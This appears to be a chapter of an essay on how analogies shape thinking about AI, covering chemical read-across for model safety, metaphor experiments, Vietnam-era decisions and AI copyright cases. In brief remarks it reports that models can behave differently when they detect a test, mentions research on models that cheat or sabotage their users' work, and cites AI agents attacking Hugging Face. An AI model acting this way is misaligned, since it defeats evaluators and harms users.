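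The Code tries to address this by including tendencies in its third condition, but it excludes a model only for differences the developer knows about. Finding those differences may require the kind of testing that the comparison was meant to avoid. That testing may still miss them, because a model, unlike a chemical, can behave differently when it detects a test.

Developers also lack a tested explanation of how misalignment arises. A toxicologist can measure how quickly the body turns one compound into another, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's training whether it will sabotage its users' work. Experiments such as MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on cheating have begun to explain parts of this, but a cause found in one model might not work the same way in the next.

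AI developers have some advantages over toxicologists. They know how they made the new model from the old one, and can put the same question to both thousands of times without harming an animal. They could also measure how well their inferences work, as the EPA did with GenRA. They would take pairs of fully tested models, predict the second model's results from the first's and a few quick tests, and count how often they were wrong. The Code doesn't require this. The first estimates would be rough, because few models have been fully tested and the tests keep changing, but they would give the AI Office some idea of how far to trust a claim that one model is as safe as another.

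## Do analogies change what people decide?

Someone who hears on a podcast that AI is like a chimpanzee may change their opinion, even though usually nobody explains why the comparison should hold. A company that compares two chemicals for ECHA has to give that explanation. Psychologists have tested how far comparisons affect what people think, mostly with problems from medicine and crime.

### Missing a useful analogy

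In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

Of 50 students who worked on the problem without help, 4 (8 per cent) found this solution. Another 47 first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines in the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. These students also read that the story might give them a hint, and 76 per cent of them found at least part of the solution.

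Much of this success depended on the hint. In a later experiment, students memorized the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students given the hint, 11 solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well. Pedone (2001) gives rounded figures for these experiments and some later ones: about 10 per cent find the solution with no story, 30 per cent with a story, and another 50 per cent after a hint.

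People more easily recall cases that look like the one in front of them. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study in which people argued a point about a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 per cent used the film in their argument when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying pattern matched. Experts are better at spotting such patterns in their own field. If people recall comparisons for AI in the same way, most will think of a robot from a film before Canada's reactor in India, even where the reactor is the better comparison.

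Analogies can also narrow people's thinking. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students who had read the general's story proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions, while students who had read nothing proposed 2.1. Of those who had read the story, 2 per cent thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 per cent of those who hadn't. The students who had read the story may have stopped looking once they had a good answer, and people might also stop once they have a bad one.

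In another version, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down the same road one after another, and 10 of these went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21. That solution doesn't work under the terms of the problem, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students had to write down every idea, even ones they rejected, so some may have known it was wrong.

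### A beast or a virus

Gick and Holyoak's students read a whole story, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a few words are enough to change what people decide. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed tougher policing or punishment, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

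In a second experiment, with 253 people recruited online, the two reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus". The figures were 71 per cent for "beast" and 54 per cent for "virus", a difference of 17 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 29. Only 7 per cent of people mentioned the metaphor when asked to pick out the most influential part of the report, and most chose the statistics. A 2013 follow-up by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

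The metaphor also affected what people chose to investigate. When they could pick one issue to look into before advising the city, 40 per cent of those who had read about a beast chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about a virus. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next.

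Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, couldn't find the effect. They used the 2013 version of the test, in which people choose among five policies, and added a report that called crime simply a "problem". They ran one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026. Each person scored 0 if their two favourite policies were both reforms, 1 if they chose one of each kind, and 2 if both involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average scores were almost the same:

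| Crime is a … | Average score |
|---|---|
| problem | 1.10 |
| beast | 1.05 |
| virus | 1.09 |

Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, but it rose whichever word people had read. The first three experiments had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that there is none. The fourth had enough people to raise that chance to over 80 per cent.

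Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Americans had changed their minds about one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the programmes' rating had fallen from 59 to 37 by 2014, but Steen and colleagues had still counted them as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform and reported the effect both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one with 526 people. They reported it again when another 521 people chose between just two policies, street patrols and school programmes.

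Reclassifying an answer after someone else has failed to find an effect is risky, because some way of sorting the data will often produce one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason for the change, and their last experiment didn't depend on it. But they ran that experiment themselves, and an effect that depends on how one policy is classified is unlikely to be large. A single word can probably change some people's views on crime, though not by much and not in every version of the test. Even in the original experiments, most people who read a description of crime as a virus wanted enforcement.

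### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected Americans' own metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. In each of 12 months, they asked roughly 1,000 people to complete the phrase "AI is like", and they got 11,790 usable answers in total. They sorted most of these into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

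They also measured how human each answer made AI sound. For an answer such as "AI is a teacher", a language model estimated how likely the word "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", and how likely "it" would be. The score is

log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, the score would be the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A score above zero means the answer makes AI sound more like a person than a thing. Over the period, Cheng and colleagues' measure of how human AI seemed rose by 34 per cent, and a similar measure of how warm it seemed rose by 41 per cent.

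People's metaphors and these scores together accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in how much they trusted AI and 18 per cent in how willing they were to use it. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. The survey can't show whether the metaphors affected their trust, because people chose their own. For example, an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it.

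In a 2020 experiment, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what appeared to be an AI assistant, though hidden people were typing its replies. The researchers first assigned each participant a description of the assistant. Some descriptions compared it to someone unskilled, such as a toddler, and others to someone highly skilled. The typists didn't know which description each participant had read. Participants who expected little rated the assistant more highly and were more willing to use it again, presumably because it did better than they expected. In a separate study, people who hadn't yet tried an assistant were more attracted to one that sounded skilled, so the same comparison can help sell a product and then make its buyers like it less.

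Even an ordinary name can affect how people judge a system. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues reported two studies, of 397 and 622 people, in which they called the same kind of system "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", a "computer program" and so on. The name affected how complex people thought the system was and, in some uses, how much they trusted it.

These experiments measured what people thought of particular systems, so they provide only weak evidence about the public debate over AI's dangers. In a more direct test, researchers would tell one randomly chosen group that AI is like the atomic bomb and another that it is like electricity, give both the same facts, and then ask how dangerous they think AI is and what governments should do about it. Judging by the research on crime, a one-sentence comparison would probably have a modest effect. Hearing the same comparison for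 years might have a larger effect, but a ten-minute experiment couldn't show that.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Students in an experiment have little at stake. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were deciding whether to go to war in Vietnam, and they often argued by analogy. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied their papers and interviewed several of them for his book *Analogies at War* (1992). He paid particular attention to three comparisons:

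| Analogy | What had happened | What it suggested for Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he invaded Poland the next year | Fight now, or fight a bigger war later |
| Korea, 1950–53 | The United States saved South Korea from a communist invasion, but China joined the war when American troops approached its border | Fight, but without provoking China |
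| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese communists defeated a French garrison, and France gave up the war | Stay out, because the United States would lose too |

Khong concluded that the Korean War analogy had the most influence. The Munich analogy could explain why Johnson went to war in Vietnam, but not why he chose a gradual bombing campaign and then ground troops when some of his advisers wanted much heavier bombing. The Korean analogy could explain both decisions. It suggested that the United States could save a southern ally but would have to fight China if it went too far.

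George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought Vietnam was more like Dien Bien Phu. In a memorandum of October 1964, he listed ways it differed from Korea. In Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. In South Vietnam it had no such mandate, governments kept falling, and the enemy were guerrillas whom the North reinforced gradually. The following June the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, attacked the French analogy in a memorandum, arguing that France had been a colonial power and that its people had been divided over the war. In July 1965 Johnson announced that he was raising American troop numbers in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

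Ball's comparison proved closer to the outcome. His list was also a good test of the Korean analogy, because a stable government and a clear front line had helped the United States save South Korea. Bundy was right that the United States was not a colonial power, but this difference mattered only if the French had lost because of colonial rule.

Historians have often suspected that leaders decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. Khong answered that Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade, and that the analogy with Korea explains the particular options they chose. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than an experiment, because the advisers still had each other to persuade and could have feared a war with China without thinking of Korea. Khong also drew on the psychologists' finding that people choose analogies by surface resemblance.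 Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries with a communist north and an anti-communist south, and the Korean War was recent.

### Known, unclear and presumed

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on the uses of history, proposed a way to handle such comparisons in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials would first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they are presuming. They would then list the similarities and differences between it and each past case that comes to mind.

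One of the book's cases began in February 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. The virus seemed to be related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The next month President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The expected epidemic never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

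An official using the procedure that March might have written something like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Known | The virus has spread among soldiers at one base and killed one of them |
| Unclear | Whether it will spread any further, and how dangerous it is |
| Presumed | It could be as deadly as the virus of 1918 |
| Likenesses to 1918 | The virus seems related, and it passes from person to person |
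| Differences from 1918 | Doctors have antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza, and nobody has found the virus outside the base |

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone. Neustadt and May recommend asking this about every presumption. An official might have answered Alexander that the government should make the vaccine but store it unless the virus appeared somewhere else.

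Neustadt and May supported their advice with case histories, and they already knew how most of them had turned out, so these cases can't show that officials who follow the procedure make better decisions. The procedure also doesn't tell officials how much risk to accept, and anyone who concluded from 1976 that warnings of epidemics are exaggerated would have done badly in March 2020. But the lists don't take long to write, and they make it harder to treat a presumption as a fact. For example, we know that AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is unclear whether far more capable agents would do such things more or less often. Someone who compares those future agents to an escaped virus is presuming an answer.

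### From comparison to law

Analogies may affect a decision long before officials make it. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collected 55 analogies and other descriptions of AI for LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey from the Institute for Law & AI. They range from a brain and an alien to a slave and "the new electricity". He describes five stages at which such comparisons can matter, with examples from AI and other technologies:

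| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Inventing the technology | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled one |
| Studying its effects | A comparison between software code and legal texts encouraged lawyers to study code |
| Deciding what needs regulating | Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines drew attention to the terrible injuries, which has worked less well against "killer robots" |
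| Choosing a policy | Early debates about nanotechnology borrowed from experience with asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
| Writing and applying laws | Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, each with different legal consequences |

Several of these examples are plausible but unproven. For instance, people might have kept investing in electric cars whatever anyone called them. Maas also cautions that a metaphor's influence has limits, citing the finding that most people wanted tougher policing even after reading a text that described crime as a virus. The effect of comparisons is easiest to trace in court, because judges have to say which earlier cases apply and why, as they did when they extended a rule about poison to cars.

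The liability of chatbot developers in the United States is a current example. Federal law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, and courts have given search engines some of the same protection. A chatbot's developer might share that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but probably not if it writes something new.

### Is an image generator a collage tool?

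In January 2023, three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and another company over Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. LawAI reports that the artists called such programs "essentially sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images and mix them together. Some critics replied that the program was more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture but doesn't keep it.

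The difference matters legally because a collage contains pieces of other people's work. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on roughly two billion images, and the model takes up about 4 gigabytes, or 2 bytes per image, which is enough for two letters of text. It therefore can't contain usable copies of all the images, but it can contain some. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose 350,000 images that appeared many times in the training data, had the program generate 500 pictures from each image's caption, and recovered near-copies of about a hundred. So the collage comparison is wrong about nearly all the images, but it describes a few better than the art inspector comparison does.

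Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023, partly because they hadn't made clear whether they thought the program contained copies of their work. In August 2024 he ruled that their revised copyright claims were plausible enough to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. He cited a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. The chief executive presumably made the comparison to impress people, but it helped the artists' case.

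European judges have since considered the same issue. In November 2025 Joanna Smith, a High Court judge in London, rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy", because the model didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. A week after her judgment, a court in Munich decided that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple requests had produced them almost word for word. The two courts were applying different laws to different kinds of work, so both could be right. Each relied on evidence about what was in the model, and comparing the model to a collage or an inspector could not have provided that evidence.

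American judges also have to decide whether training AI on copyrighted works is "fair use", which the law allows without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on a suit by several authors against Anthropic. The authors feared a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will compete with them. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because an AI model, unlike a schoolchild, can help one person produce countless competing books in very little time. That difference matters because courts deciding fair use must consider harm to the market for the original work. But the two judges reached the same result on training. Alsup ruled for Anthropic, though not on its library of pirated books, and Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered hardly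 any evidence that their sales would suffer.
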